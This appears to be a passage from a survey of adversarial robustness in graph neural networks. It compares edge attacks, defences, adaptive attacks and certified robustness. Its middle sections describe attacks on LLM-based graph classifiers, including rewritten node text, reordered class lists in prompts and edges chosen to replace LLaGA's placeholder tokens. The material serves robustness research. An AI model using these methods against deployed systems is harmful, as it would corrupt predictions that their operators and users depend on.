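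The simple baseline had an average rank of 2.3 on heterophilous graphs, ahead of most of the published attacks. However, against a GCN with one edge, it came only fifth on Squirrel and sixth on Chameleon, so its good average rank must come from other victim models or larger budgets. Its success rate on Squirrel also had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. On homophilous graphs it was usually the weakest attack, with an average rank of 6.3, although it was the best attack against PNA on CiteSeer and PubMed with one edge. It is still a useful check, because an elaborate attack that cannot beat it is not worth the extra computation.

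### A large graph does not protect a single node

On OGBN-Arxiv, only three attacks and two victims finished within Ngo and colleagues' 120-hour limit. SGA was the strongest attack, flipping 36.7% of a GCN's targets with one edge and 58.7% with five, compared with 23.3% and 39.3% for PR-BCD and 16.0% and 36.7% for the baseline. SGA's one-edge rate is about the same as on much smaller networks. This makes sense because a GCN's prediction depends on the nodes a few links away, regardless of the graph's size.

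SGA's success rate against the GCN had almost levelled off by the third edge, at 56.0%. Twenty of the 50 targets had been picked for a high degree or a wide margin. If the attack failed on those 20 and few others, its success rate would level off just below 60%.

Geisler and colleagues had found the opposite order on this graph, with PR-BCD well ahead of SGA. But their PR-BCD used the victim model's gradients and could change more edges for targets with higher degree. Ngo and colleagues' version chose edges using a separate GCN and could change at most five.

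### No GNN is reliably the most robust

GraphSAGE was the most robust model on the citation networks. Averaged over budgets of one to five edges, Nettack flipped the predictions for 44.8% of target nodes on GraphSAGE before retraining, compared with 48.5% on GIN, the next best. After retraining, the figure was 48.0% for GraphSAGE and between 53.4% and 57.4% for the other three models.

These gaps are small compared with the effect of tuning. Many studies attack a model with fixed default settings, whereas a real user would tune it first. For GIN, tuning changed SGA's success after retraining by about 15 points on average. Tuned models were generally more vulnerable on Cora and CiteSeer, but on PubMed tuning sometimes made models more robust, particularly GraphSAGE.

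GraphSAGE also did worse than the GCN in other tests. On OGBN-Arxiv, SGA flipped 71.3% of its targets with five edges when attacking GraphSAGE, a larger share than for the GCN. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?*, tested BadGraph, an attack in which an LLM picks one edge to add and one to delete at each target. On Cora, with node features from a language model, these edge changes lowered GraphSAGE's accuracy from 86.0% to 70.2% and a GCN's from 87.1% to 78.1%.

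Feature quality also mattered. When Chen and colleagues made random edge changes on OGBN-Arxiv, a GCN's accuracy fell from 65.4% to 60.9% with word-based features, but rose from 70.2% to 70.6% with features that included an LLM's written explanations. False neighbours have less influence when a node's description clearly indicates its class.

### Models that read the text

In some newer systems, a language model makes the prediction itself. In ZeroGAR, Zhang and colleagues compared three groups of pre-trained models. The first group uses a GNN to represent each node and typically compares the result with a representation of each class description. The second describes a node and its neighbours in words and asks an LLM for the class. The third converts the neighbourhood into special tokens and gives them to an LLM with the node's text.

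The attacker could change edges, rewrite the text of some nodes, or inject new nodes with their own text. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each model lost, averaged over six graphs and three budgets.

| Model group | Edge changes | Rewritten text | Injected nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN predictors | 18.4% | 8.3% | 19.2% |
| LLMs that read a description of the graph | 3.1% | 21.2% | 0.7% |
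| LLMs that read graph tokens | 2.5% | 20.3% | 7.0% |

So the groups that resisted edge changes were the ones most exposed to rewritten text. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the target's own text, which an LLM can still use when only the edges change. Stronger language models relied on that text more. Vicuna-7B, an older model, lost 13.1% of its accuracy to edge changes, while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B lost nothing on average. Both lost more than 22% to rewritten text, compared with 16.1% for Vicuna.

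The low averages for edge changes combine large losses with small gains. Among the five models that read graph tokens, GraphGPT lost 15.1% and GOFA 13.9%, while the other three became slightly more accurate. LLaGA, one of those three, scored only 14.8% on the clean version of Cora, barely above the 14.3% expected from guessing among seven classes, so it had almost no accuracy above chance to lose. GOFA's result is more informative because it scored 67.5% on clean Cora. Its accuracy fell to 55.5% after five edge changes per target, which is a considerable drop but smaller than that of GraphCLIP, the best of the GNN predictors, which fell from 63.1% to 44.1%.

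The text attack was also drastic. An LLM rewrote the text of 10%, 20% or 40% of the test nodes, about 23% on average, with instructions to move each away from its predicted class. A loss of 21% therefore suggests that the LLM-based models misclassified most of the rewritten nodes. Some of the new texts may describe a different subject, which would make a changed prediction reasonable. The edge and text columns show what each group depends on, but the two attacks were not equal in size.

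### Do attacks computed on a GCN understate the risk?

Zhang and colleagues chose all their edge changes with SGA, using a GCN as the surrogate. A GNN predictor resembles that surrogate much more closely than an LLM does, so comparing the two could make LLM-based systems look safer than they are.

Edges chosen on a GCN can still do severe damage to a system with an LLM, so the surrogate is not the whole explanation. In *TrustGLM*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2025) ran Nettack and PR-BCD on a GCN and applied the resulting edge changes to three such systems. Under Nettack, LLaGA, this time trained on the graphs it had to classify, fell from 87.8% to 50.0% on Cora and from 73.1% to 30.2% on a network of Amazon products. A text attack that swaps in similar words did less damage on the product network, leaving LLaGA at 45.7%. The rule that LLM-based systems are mainly vulnerable to text attacks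 therefore has at least one clear exception. GraphPrompter, another of the three, fell only from 67.7% to 60.5% on Cora and hardly changed on PubMed.

The difference between LLaGA and GraphPrompter comes from how each system feeds the graph to the LLM. LLaGA turns a node's neighbourhood into a fixed-length sequence, where each position represents a place in a tree of neighbours. A new edge changes what the LLM reads at those positions. GraphPrompter runs a GNN over the graph but also gives the LLM the node's text, which edge changes do not affect.

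An attack designed for LLaGA can be stronger still. If a node has fewer neighbours than the sequence has room for, LLaGA fills the gaps with placeholders. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* describes an attacker who adds edges so that chosen nodes take the places of the placeholders. These can be ordinary nodes from outside the target's two-link neighbourhood, one hub, or several hubs. The paper gives a budget of 10% of the edges for its experiments. LLaGA's accuracy after evasion attacks was:

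| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Nettack | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Metattack | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Placeholders replaced by distant nodes | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| By one hub | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| By several hubs | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

On Cora and CiteSeer, the standard attacks did clearly less damage to LLaGA than the tailored attack, so results from them alone understate its vulnerability. The success of hubs as new neighbours helps explain the gap. A GCN gives a hub's features very little weight, so an attack computed on a GCN tends to add neighbours with few links. LLaGA's sequence does not reduce the weight of hubs in this way. On PubMed, however, Metattack did slightly more damage than the tailored attack.

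Retraining LLaGA's projector on the graph that Metattack had altered raised LLaGA's accuracy on Cora from 0.44 to 0.79, whereas Ngo and colleagues found that retraining had the opposite effect on ordinary GNNs. The projector can apparently adapt to the false edges if it is trained on them.

The best evidence on LLMs that read the graph as a written prompt comes from Chen and colleagues, whose BadGraph attack chooses edges without using a GNN's gradients. On Cora, BadGraph's edge changes lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 71.9% to 67.0%, while its text changes lowered it to 25.6% and both together to 17.0%. On OGBN-Arxiv, its edge changes lowered accuracy from 64.6% to 55.6%, a larger drop than any of the standard edge attacks caused. But on Cora, random edge changes did slightly more harm than BadGraph's, so the LLM choosing BadGraph's edges was evidently not finding the most damaging ones.

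A GCN surrogate therefore understates how vulnerable some systems are, especially those that present the neighbourhood to the LLM in a form unlike a GCN's average. Prompt-based LLMs are probably less sensitive to edges, since edges from every source tried so far had a modest effect. However, none of these attacks searched for edges by testing them on the LLM itself, and better searches have repeatedly led to much more damaging attacks on ordinary GNNs.

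### Graph transformers

The same problem arises with graph transformers, in which each node can use information from every other node. Most of these models add a positional encoding to make use of the edges. This is a set of numbers that describes where a node sits in the graph, and it may be based on shortest paths, random walks or the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian. One new edge can shorten the paths between many pairs of nodes, so its effects can spread further than in a GCN, where they stay within a few links.

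Gradient attacks such as PGD and PR-BCD don't work directly on graph transformers, because the attacks need fractional edges and many of the models' encodings accept only whole ones. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) replaced such components with continuous versions. Each replacement must match the original when all edges are whole, change smoothly in between, and take little compute.

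Graphormer learns a separate vector for each possible degree. If an attack adds 0.4 of an edge to a node with three edges, no vector exists for a degree of 3.4, so the attack uses 0.6 times the vector for three plus 0.4 times the vector for four. Shortest paths need a different treatment, because even an edge with a very small weight would count as a full shortcut. Foth and colleagues give each edge a length of one divided by its weight. An edge of weight 0.1 then has a length of 10 and hardly affects the distances until the attack increases its weight.

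They applied this approach to five architectures and found that graph transformers can be extremely fragile, in some cases more so than ordinary GNNs. Their most striking result, accuracy cut in half by changing 2% of the edges, comes from injecting nodes in a graph classification task, not from node classification. For node classification, they attacked the models on CLUSTER, a benchmark whose test graphs the model has not seen during training.

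### Foundation models and their other inputs

A graph foundation model has to convert graphs with different nodes and features into one common form. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (Kumar and Mishra, 2026) attacked six such models at prediction time. For three of them, an attacker who could change only the inputs made more than half of the correct predictions wrong in the worst case.

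Of the three models, GraphAny was the most vulnerable. Changing node features cut its accuracy by up to 98%, and on Cora, changing about four feature entries per node was enough to halve it. OFA and ZeroG compare each node with a written description of each class. Kumar and Mishra changed at most eight words per description and kept the new text similar to the old. This cut ZeroG's accuracy by 69% on CiteSeer and OFA's by 63% on PubMed, although the OFA test used a stand-in for part of the model. The same attack had no effect on ZeroG on two social networks.

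Changing a class description is efficient because it alters every node's score for that class. However, it requires a different kind of access, because the attacker must change text that the service itself supplies. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues found a similar weakness in the list of possible classes that some systems give the LLM. When they put unrelated classes at the front of the list, accuracy on a network of computer products fell from 78.3% to 20.9% for GraphPrompter and from 87.4% to 77.7% for LLaGA.

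An attack tailored to a model is not always stronger than a standard one. OpenGraph builds its inputs from a decomposition of the adjacency matrix, and Kumar and Mishra designed an edge attack for that decomposition. With 20% of the edges changed on Cora, their attack removed 3.7% of OpenGraph's accuracy, less than the 8.6% removed by random changes. Metattack and PGD, two standard attacks computed on a GCN, removed 23.1% and 24.7%. On PubMed, PGD removed 63.2%, twice as much as the tailored attack, which would put OpenGraph among the models that can lose more than half of their correct predictions.

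The paper also states that larger graphs weaken edge attacks. In its own tests, however, OpenGraph's losses were greatest on PubMed, the largest of the three citation networks. Kumar and Mishra link these losses to how little OpenGraph's accuracy exceeds chance on each graph, which seems a better explanation than size.

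## What defences achieve

Most of the models in these comparisons had no defence beyond their architecture. Researchers have mainly tried to protect GNNs by removing suspicious edges from the graph, replacing the average over neighbours with something harder to distort, or training the model on attacked graphs. Many of these defences look effective against edges that an attacker chose using an ordinary GCN, but far fewer withstand an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

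### Cleaning the graph

Wu and colleagues based a defence, now usually called Jaccard-GCN, on their finding that attacks tend to link dissimilar papers. It scores every edge with their measure of shared words, deletes the edges that fall below a threshold, and trains an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph. Any threshold above zero would have removed both links that Nettack inserted in their example. The filter also deletes some genuine citations, because papers on the same subject can use different vocabulary.

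At each layer of the neural network, GNNGuard computes the cosine similarity between the representations of each pair of linked nodes. It cuts the edge if the similarity is too low and otherwise uses the similarity to set the edge's weight. It also smooths the weights from one layer to the next.

Pro-GNN learns a new graph during training. It alternates between updating the GNN's weights and the graph's edges, which can take fractional values. The loss for the edges includes the classification error and the distance from the original graph. It also favours graphs with few edges, similar features at both ends of each edge, and an adjacency matrix of low rank, meaning that a few patterns can describe most of the edges. SVD-GCN uses only the last idea. It replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, because Nettack's edges mostly affect the fine detail that the approximation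 discards.

These defences depend on a property that separates false edges from genuine ones. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* points out that researchers often find this property by studying a single attack, such as Nettack. An attacker who knows the property can restrict the search to edges that will pass the filter.

### Replacing the average

Robust aggregation keeps all the edges but limits how far a few unusual neighbours can move the result. The simplest version takes a median, but a median depends on ranking the values, which makes it awkward to train by gradient descent. Geisler and colleagues therefore use a Soft Median, a weighted mean in which values near the median count for more:

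weight of node v ∝ exp( −cᵥ / (T√d) )

Here cᵥ is the distance between node v's representation and the neighbourhood's median, which is taken separately in each dimension, and d is the number of dimensions. The temperature T controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. A very high T gives the ordinary mean, while a T near zero selects the node closest to the median.

In the toy graph, the target has +0.2 and its two neighbours have +0.6. With T = 0.5, inserting neighbours at −1 gives these results:

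| Insertions | Mean | Median | Soft Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 2 | −0.12 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.40 | −0.46 |

The mean moves the target to class B after two insertions, while both medians keep it in class A until the third. At that point, half of the values are false, and the medians place the target further into class B than the mean does.

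Geisler and colleagues proved that the Soft Median has a breakdown point of one half, the best possible, for any finite temperature, but they caution that this does not prove robustness to attacks. In their experiments, they first diffused the graph, replacing each node's direct links with weighted links to a wider neighbourhood. They then changed 10% of the edges in Cora-ML, choosing them with PR-BCD on a plain GCN. Accuracy fell from 82.4% to 75.2% for the Soft Median, from 81.8% to 66.7% for Jaccard-GCN, and to 64.5% for the plain GCN.

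Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, explain why median-like methods fail as the attacker adds more edges. They describe aggregation as minimising a penalty on the difference y between the two ends of each edge. The slope of the penalty measures how strongly the edge pulls its ends together:

| Method | Penalty | Pull |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | y² | 2y |
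| Soft Median and similar methods | y | 1 |
| RUNG, for y below γ | y − y²/(2γ) | 1 − y/γ |
| RUNG, for y of γ or more | γ/2 | 0 |

In a GCN, the neighbour most dissimilar to a node influences it most. A median-like penalty gives every neighbour equal influence, so one extreme value does little harm, but the effects of many false edges add up. RUNG, Hou and colleagues' method, reduces a neighbour's influence as the difference grows and ignores the edge once the difference reaches a threshold γ.

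If we set γ to 1 in the toy graph and leave out the adjustment for degree, the genuine neighbours differ from the target by 0.4 and pull with a strength of 0.6. Neighbours at −1 differ by 1.2 and have no pull, however many the attacker adds. The attacker therefore has to use nodes more like the target, which are less useful for changing its class. Hou and colleagues found that attacks on RUNG concentrated on edges with small differences.

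### Training on attacked graphs

Adversarial training leaves the graph alone and looks for weights that work well even on the worst permitted graph:

minimise over θ the maximum of L_train( f_θ(Ĝ) ) over Ĝ in Φ(G)

Nobody can solve this exactly for a realistic GNN, so Gosch and colleagues alternate between attacking the current model and adjusting its weights to reduce the loss on the attacked graph. The first ten rounds use no attack, and each later round starts a new attack from the clean graph.

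Gosch and colleagues argue that earlier attempts achieved little partly because the models had no way to adapt. A GCN can change its weight matrices, but it always averages over neighbours in the same way. They used GPRGNN instead, which learns how much to rely on nodes at each distance:

Z = softmax( γ₀H + γ₁ÂH + γ₂Â²H + … )

H holds class scores that a small network computes from each node's own features, and the weights γ₀, γ₁ and so on are learned. These weights are unrelated to RUNG's threshold. If all but γ₀ are zero, the model ignores the edges. Gosch and colleagues call the combination of learnable weights and adversarial training robust diffusion.

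In the toy graph, giving weight to the target's own features can prevent an error under attack but cause one when there is no attack. After two insertions, the average at the target is −0.12, but a model that weights the average and the target's own +0.2 equally gets 0.04 and still predicts class A. If the target's own number is instead −0.2 and nobody attacks, the average is +0.33, and a model that gives the target's own number 70% of the weight gets −0.04 and misclassifies the target. Training has to balance errors caused by attacks against errors caused by misleading features.

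Gosch and colleagues tested the models on nodes absent from training to rule out memorisation of the clean graph. The attacks were adaptive, using each model's own gradients. These are the accuracies on CiteSeer with a global budget of 25% of the edges at the test nodes. Adversarial training used LR-BCD, the attack that adds local budgets.

| Model | No attack | LR-BCD | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|
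| GCN | 72.0% | 45.3% | 38.0% |
| GCN, adversarial training | 71.8% | 56.2% | 46.1% |
| Soft Median | 72.9% | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| GPRGNN | 74.2% | 50.8% | 45.9% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 73.7% | 70.1% | 60.9% |

GPRGNN gained far more from adversarial training than the GCN, and lost only half a point of clean accuracy. On WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, the LR-BCD attack reduced a GCN's accuracy from 74.6% to 35.4% and that of the adversarially trained GPRGNN from 73.3% to 62.8%. Training reduced clean accuracy more on Squirrel, a heterophilous graph, where the trained GPRGNN scored 37.8% and a GCN scored 42.0%. Under attack, the trained GPRGNN still scored 33.8%, while the GCN fell to 15.8%.

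The attack used in training affects what the model learns. On a small social network, GPRGNN learned to ignore the edges almost completely when trained without a local budget (a limit on how many edges the attacker can change at each node), but continued to use them when trained with one. This makes sense because a node's neighbours are unreliable evidence of its class if an attacker can replace all of them.

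The CiteSeer model's reliance on edges is harder to judge. Kipf and Welling's network without edges scored only 46.5% on CiteSeer, but Gosch and colleagues also used self-training, which gave their models pseudo-labels for thousands of other papers. A network without edges might do much better with the same pseudo-labels, and the fairest comparison would be with a network trained that way. The attacks in these tests also came from the same family as those used in training. A later attack, EvA, did more damage to a GCN than PR-BCD did, so 70.1% is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy.

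### What adaptive attacks did to seven defences

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* is the most thorough test of whether earlier defences withstand an informed attacker. Before running any experiments, the researchers sorted 49 published defences into categories and picked seven, usually the most cited in their category. The seven were Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, Pro-GNN, GNNGuard, the Soft Median, GRAND and RGCN. GRAND trains on copies of the data with randomly deleted features, and RGCN represents each node by a probability distribution. The study left out adversarial training.

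They tested evasion and poisoning on Cora-ML and CiteSeer, against the whole test set and against single nodes. For the single-node attacks, they drew 120 targets per data split, with degrees from 1 to 25, to include both hubs and poorly connected nodes. They tuned each defence to be as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy, because many did badly with their published settings. The attacker knew everything about the model, including its defence.

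The study designed a separate attack for each defence, but the procedure was broadly the same:

1. Work out how the defence operates and try simple attacks, such as edges that worked against a related model.
2. Run a gradient attack on the defended model itself.
3. If part of the defence blocks or distorts the gradients, replace or remove that part while searching for edges.
4. Choose a better attack loss and tune the attack's settings.
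5. Test the edges on the complete defence.

SVD-GCN shows why the third step matters. Gradients through its low-rank approximation are too unstable to be much use to an attacker. The researchers replaced the approximation with a simpler formula that weights each new edge by how well it fits the graph's main patterns. This steered the attack towards edges that would survive the approximation, many of them links to high-degree nodes. With a budget of 2% of the edges on Cora-ML, the attack reduced accuracy to below 24%. In Geisler and colleagues' experiments on the same graph, with fewer labels, SVD-GCN's accuracy was still 72.4% after PR-BCD changed 10% of the edges. However, PR-BCD had chosen those edges by attacking a plain GCN.

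To compare defences across budgets, the study plotted accuracy against the number of changes and measured the area under the curve. For attacks on the whole test set, it counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores edges, since a defender whose accuracy fell below that level would do better to discard the graph. Adaptive attacks reduced these areas by 40% on average compared with attacks computed on an ordinary GCN.

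A 40% loss was enough to remove most of the defences' advantage, because an undefended GCN is also fairly robust by this measure. Under attacks on the whole test set, almost half of the seven defences did worse than the GCN, and most of the others were about as robust. GRAND and the Soft Median kept some advantage in some settings.

Some defences took little work to break. The first successful attack on Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour, and the first on SVD-GCN about three days. Attacking Pro-GNN required a combination of tricks, including training several copies with different random starting weights, because edges that worked against one copy often failed against another. In 15 of 16 comparisons, the attack designed for a model did more damage to it than attacks designed for the others. The study therefore recommends its collection of altered graphs only as a minimum test. A defence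 that fails on them is not robust, but one that passes may still fail against an attack designed for it.

### GNNGuard's low misclassification rate

Ngo and colleagues reported much better results for defences in 2026. Averaged over their seven attacks on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, a single edge change made GNNGuard misclassify 5.0% of the targets before retraining and 5.9% after. The published attacks had flipped a plain GCN's predictions for roughly a quarter to a third of its targets. GRAND was the second-best defence on these graphs.

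Most of these attacks used a surrogate model without the defence to select edges. The results therefore show how GNNGuard performs against an attacker who doesn't know about it. Ngo and colleagues left out attacks designed to get around each defence in order to represent a practical setting, in which neither side knows the other's model or strategy. That assumption is reasonable for some outsiders, but GNNGuard is a well-known published method, and an attacker who merely suspects that the defender filters out dissimilar neighbours could avoid adding them.

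The standard attacks also seem to have been poorly matched to the defences. L¹D-RND, the simple baseline, was the strongest attack in 19 of 45 evasion tests on defended models, although it was usually the weakest on undefended models of the same graphs. Searching carefully for edges that fool a GCN helps little if the defence then removes them.

Ngo and colleagues ran one attack, PR-BCD, directly on defended models, and the results differed only marginally from those of the version that used a surrogate. This could mean that the defences are robust, or that the attack lacked the gradients it relies on, since an edge that a filter has cut provides none. The attacks in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* avoided this problem by switching off such filters during the search.

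Hou and colleagues' results suggest GNNGuard is much weaker than the 5% figure implies. They ran PGD directly on it on Cora-ML, with a budget of one-fifth of each target's degree, or one edge for a node with five. Accuracy on the targets fell from 82.7% to 44.0%, a loss of almost half its correct predictions. The two studies used different targets and budgets, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

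On Chameleon, a heterophilous graph, GNNGuard deleted every edge, so its misclassification rate was zero under every attack. This rate counts only changed predictions, because every target was a node that the model had classified correctly before the attack. A model that ignores the edges and labels only 30% of the nodes correctly would also score zero, because the test would draw its targets from that 30%. Ngo and colleagues rightly treat the result as a failure of GNNGuard under heterophily.

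Average misclassification rates for defended models ranged from 20.1% to 40.8% on homophilous graphs, depending on the attack budget, and from 16.1% to 23.3% on heterophilous ones. Ngo and colleagues suggest that heterophilous graphs resist attacks better. But changing a single edge did more damage to undefended models on heterophilous graphs than on homophilous ones, so some of the apparent resistance may come from defences that make little use of the edges.

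Some newer defences have had even less demanding tests. *GJDNet* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares each neighbour's similarity to the target with the neighbourhood's mean or median, and filters out neighbours that are unusually similar or dissimilar. It was more accurate than nine other models on Cora and CiteSeer when a gradient attack changed up to 25% of the edges. However, Cui and colleagues describe no attack adapted to GJDNet, and an attacker who knew about the filter could choose neighbours of typical similarity.

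### What a defence costs, and when to ignore the graph

A network that ignores edges is a useful minimum standard for defences. Hou and colleagues compared one with defended models on Cora-ML, with 10% of the nodes labelled, and attacked each model directly with PGD. The first four columns give accuracy over the whole test set under global budgets. The last three give accuracy on single targets, with budgets relative to each target's degree.

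| Model | No attack | 10% of edges | 20% of edges | 40% of edges | Targets, no attack | 20% of degree | 100% of degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without edges | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| GCN | 85.0% | 69.6% | 60.9% | 48.4% | 82.7% | 40.7% | 2.7% |
| Jaccard-GCN | 83.7% | 68.3% | 60.0% | 49.1% | 81.3% | 46.0% | 4.7% |
| GNNGuard | 83.1% | 70.2% | 63.1% | 51.0% | 82.7% | 44.0% | 14.0% |
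| Pro-GNN | 85.6% | 71.0% | 63.0% | 51.3% | 84.7% | 47.3% | 4.0% |
| Soft Median | 85.0% | 75.5% | 69.5% | 58.1% | 80.0% | 72.7% | 46.7% |
| RUNG | 84.6% | 75.7% | 71.8% | 65.1% | 84.0% | 75.3% | 70.7% |

Over the whole test set, the defences' clean accuracy was at most two points below a GCN's, and Pro-GNN's was slightly higher. This fits a finding in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* that models with higher clean accuracy also tended to be more robust. SVD-GCN is an exception, with a clean accuracy of 78.1% in Geisler and colleagues' experiments, almost five points below a GCN's.

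The three cleaning methods, however, achieved little. With 20% of the edges changed, all three were less accurate than the network that ignores the graph. The Soft Median was still more accurate than that network at the same budget, and RUNG matched the network's accuracy even with 40% of the edges changed. In attacks on single nodes, a budget equal to the target's degree was enough to make every defended model less accurate than the network that ignores the graph.

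RUNG's results are impressive, but its own developers produced them, using one kind of attack. Like GNNGuard, RUNG removes edges completely, so a gradient search can miss them. Its accuracy on single targets levelled off at 69.3% as the attack budget grew to twice the target's degree, close to the 72.6% of the network without edges. By then, RUNG's predictions may have depended mainly on each node's own features.

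Whether to use the graph depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose an attack occurs with probability p and can change as many edges as the target has. A GCN's expected accuracy on the target is then 82.7 − 80p, which falls below the 72.6 achieved without the graph once p exceeds about 13%. The break-even point is about 22% for the Soft Median and about 86% for RUNG. These figures are rough because accuracy on the targets varied by several points between data splits, but an undefended GCN makes sense only where attacks on individual nodes are fairly rare.

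A defence can also lower accuracy more than the attack it is meant to stop. Wang (2025), in *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses*, removed the 20% of CiteSeer's edges that a spectral score rated least stable. This lowered a GCN's clean accuracy from 68.4% to 66.2%. The strongest attack in the experiment, which added 678 edges, lowered the unpruned GCN to the same 66.2%, while the pruned one scored 66.3%. Pruning raised accuracy by 0.1 points under this attack but lowered it by more than a point under a weaker one with a 5% budget. Wang chose the attack's edges on the original graph and added the same ones to both versions, so the attack was not adapted to the defence.

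Some defences require too much computation to use on large graphs. Pro-GNN and GRAND can take several days to evaluate even on small citation networks. The Soft Median needs much less computation, and Geisler and colleagues combined it with PPRGo, a GNN designed for very large graphs, on a citation network of 111 million papers. An attacker who could change a quarter of a target's edges succeeded about 90% of the time without the Soft Median and about 30% of the time with it.

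## When a prediction can be proved stable

SVD-GCN looked robust until someone designed an attack against it, and the same could happen to any defence that has only survived known attacks. A certificate removes this risk for an individual prediction by proving that no change within a stated budget can alter the prediction, even if the change comes from an attack that nobody has invented yet.

An attack gives an upper bound on a model's worst-case accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound. If an attack lowers accuracy to 60%, and 40% of the nodes have a correct prediction with a certificate, the worst-case accuracy is between 40% and 60%. For the remaining 20% of nodes, nobody knows whether a better attack could change the prediction or a better proof could certify it. The certified ratio is the share of nodes with a certificate, and the certified accuracy is the share whose prediction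 is both certified and correct.

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. For example, a network that ignores edges has a perfect certified ratio against edge changes, whatever its accuracy.

### Voting over random copies

Randomised smoothing can produce certificates for any GNN. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of the graph, runs the trained model on each copy, and gives every node the class predicted for it most often. The certificate applies to this vote, not to the model's prediction on the unaltered graph.

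Suppose the random step deletes each edge independently with probability 0.9 and never adds any, and class A wins in 95% of the copies. An attacker now inserts r edges. In a share 0.9^r of the new copies, the random step deletes all r false edges, and those copies look exactly like copies of the original graph. Class A wins in 95% of them. Even if A loses in every other copy, its overall share is at least

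0.95 × 0.9^r

A's share of the vote is at least 0.855 after one edge insertion and 0.505 after six, so A still wins. After seven, the bound falls to 0.454, which is too low to prove that A wins. These bounds hold wherever the attacker inserts the edges and however the GNN works.

The same reasoning gives a much larger guarantee against deletions. If the attacker deletes r edges, a share 0.9^r of the original copies already lack all of those edges. At worst, these include every copy in which A lost, so A's share after the attack is at least 1 − 0.05/0.9^r. This stays above one half for up to 21 deletions.

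The drawback is that the model has to classify each node with only about a tenth of the edges. A paper with four edges loses all of them in 66% of the copies, and the GCN then classifies it from its own words alone. For any paper with six edges or fewer, this happens in more than half the copies, so the vote always matches the prediction from the words alone. For a typical Cora paper, the guarantee in this example therefore comes largely from ignoring the graph, although the graph may still have helped to train the weights.

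Deleting fewer edges weakens the guarantee. With a deletion probability of 0.5 or less, this method cannot certify even one insertion, because at least half the new copies would contain the inserted edge.

### Treating edges and gaps differently

Earlier smoothing methods for binary data flipped every entry with the same probability. This doesn't work for a graph, because nearly all possible edges are missing. On Cora-ML, a flip probability of 1% would give each paper about 28 random neighbours, compared with the about six it has.

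Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, therefore use two probabilities, p₋ for deleting an existing edge and p₊ for adding a missing one. In one experiment on Cora-ML, they set p₋ to 0.4 and p₊ to 0.00002. On average, a copy then loses about 3,200 of its 7,981 edges and gains about 80 false ones.

With both kinds of flip, the proof has to consider every classifier that could have produced the observed vote and find the one that would do worst on the altered graph. Bojchevski and colleagues do this in three steps:

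1. Group the random copies by how many of the attacker's changed entries the random step flipped. Within a group, every copy has the same ratio between its probability of coming from the original graph and its probability of coming from the altered one.
2. Starting with the highest ratio, assign groups to class A until they account for its share of the original vote. The last group may be assigned only in part.
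3. Add up the probability of the assigned groups under the altered graph. If the total exceeds one half, the prediction is certified.

For r changes there are only r + 1 groups, however large the graph is. An earlier method could need up to about 60 trillion for Cora-ML. Voting is now the slow part. Bojchevski and colleagues drew a million copies for each certificate, and certifying all the test nodes in Cora-ML took less than 25 minutes. Because the vote shares are estimates, each certificate holds with 99% confidence.

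The benefit of separate probabilities is clearest for node features, where the entries record words. The table gives the average number of word changes that Bojchevski and colleagues could certify for a GCN:

| Chance of deleting a word | Chance of adding a word | Deletions certified | Additions certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 60% | 1% | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| 80% | 1% | 12.65 | 4.94 |
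| 80% | 0% | 18.66 | 2.14 |

The last row is the deletion-only case from the worked example. Even a unanimous vote could certify at most three additions there, because 0.8³ is 0.51 and 0.8⁴ is 0.41.

Edges were harder to certify than words, and inserted edges, which are also the most effective attacks, were the hardest. The settings for Cora-ML show why. With p₋ at 0.4 and p₊ at 0.00002, the two-class version of the proof covers a single insertion only if A loses in fewer than 17 of every million copies. Raising either probability would relax this requirement but also damage the graph, and accuracy fell as the edge probabilities rose.

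The ranking of models depended on what the attacker could change. GAT had the highest certified ratio for words, while APPNP had the highest for edges. Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of the models was really robust, especially to edge changes.

They also suggest using certificates against deletion when the graph may already contain false edges. If deleting any three or fewer edges cannot change a prediction, and the graph contains at most three false edges, then the prediction is the same as it would be on the unknown clean graph. This holds only if the defender did not train the model on the false edges.

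*Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (2020) also applies smoothing to any GNN and proves that its guarantee is tight, meaning that nobody could prove a larger one from the vote shares alone. Doing so would require knowing something about the model, such as how far information travels in it.

### An attack that removes certificates

Akhondzadeh and colleagues used their evolutionary attack, EvA, to lower the certified ratio of an adversarially trained GPRGNN on Cora-ML. They applied Bojchevski and colleagues' smoothing with a p₋ of 0.4 and a p₊ of 0.001. The certificates covered up to three deletions and no insertions. Drawing new random copies for every candidate attack would have been very slow, so they reused the original copies and redrew only the entries that candidate had changed.

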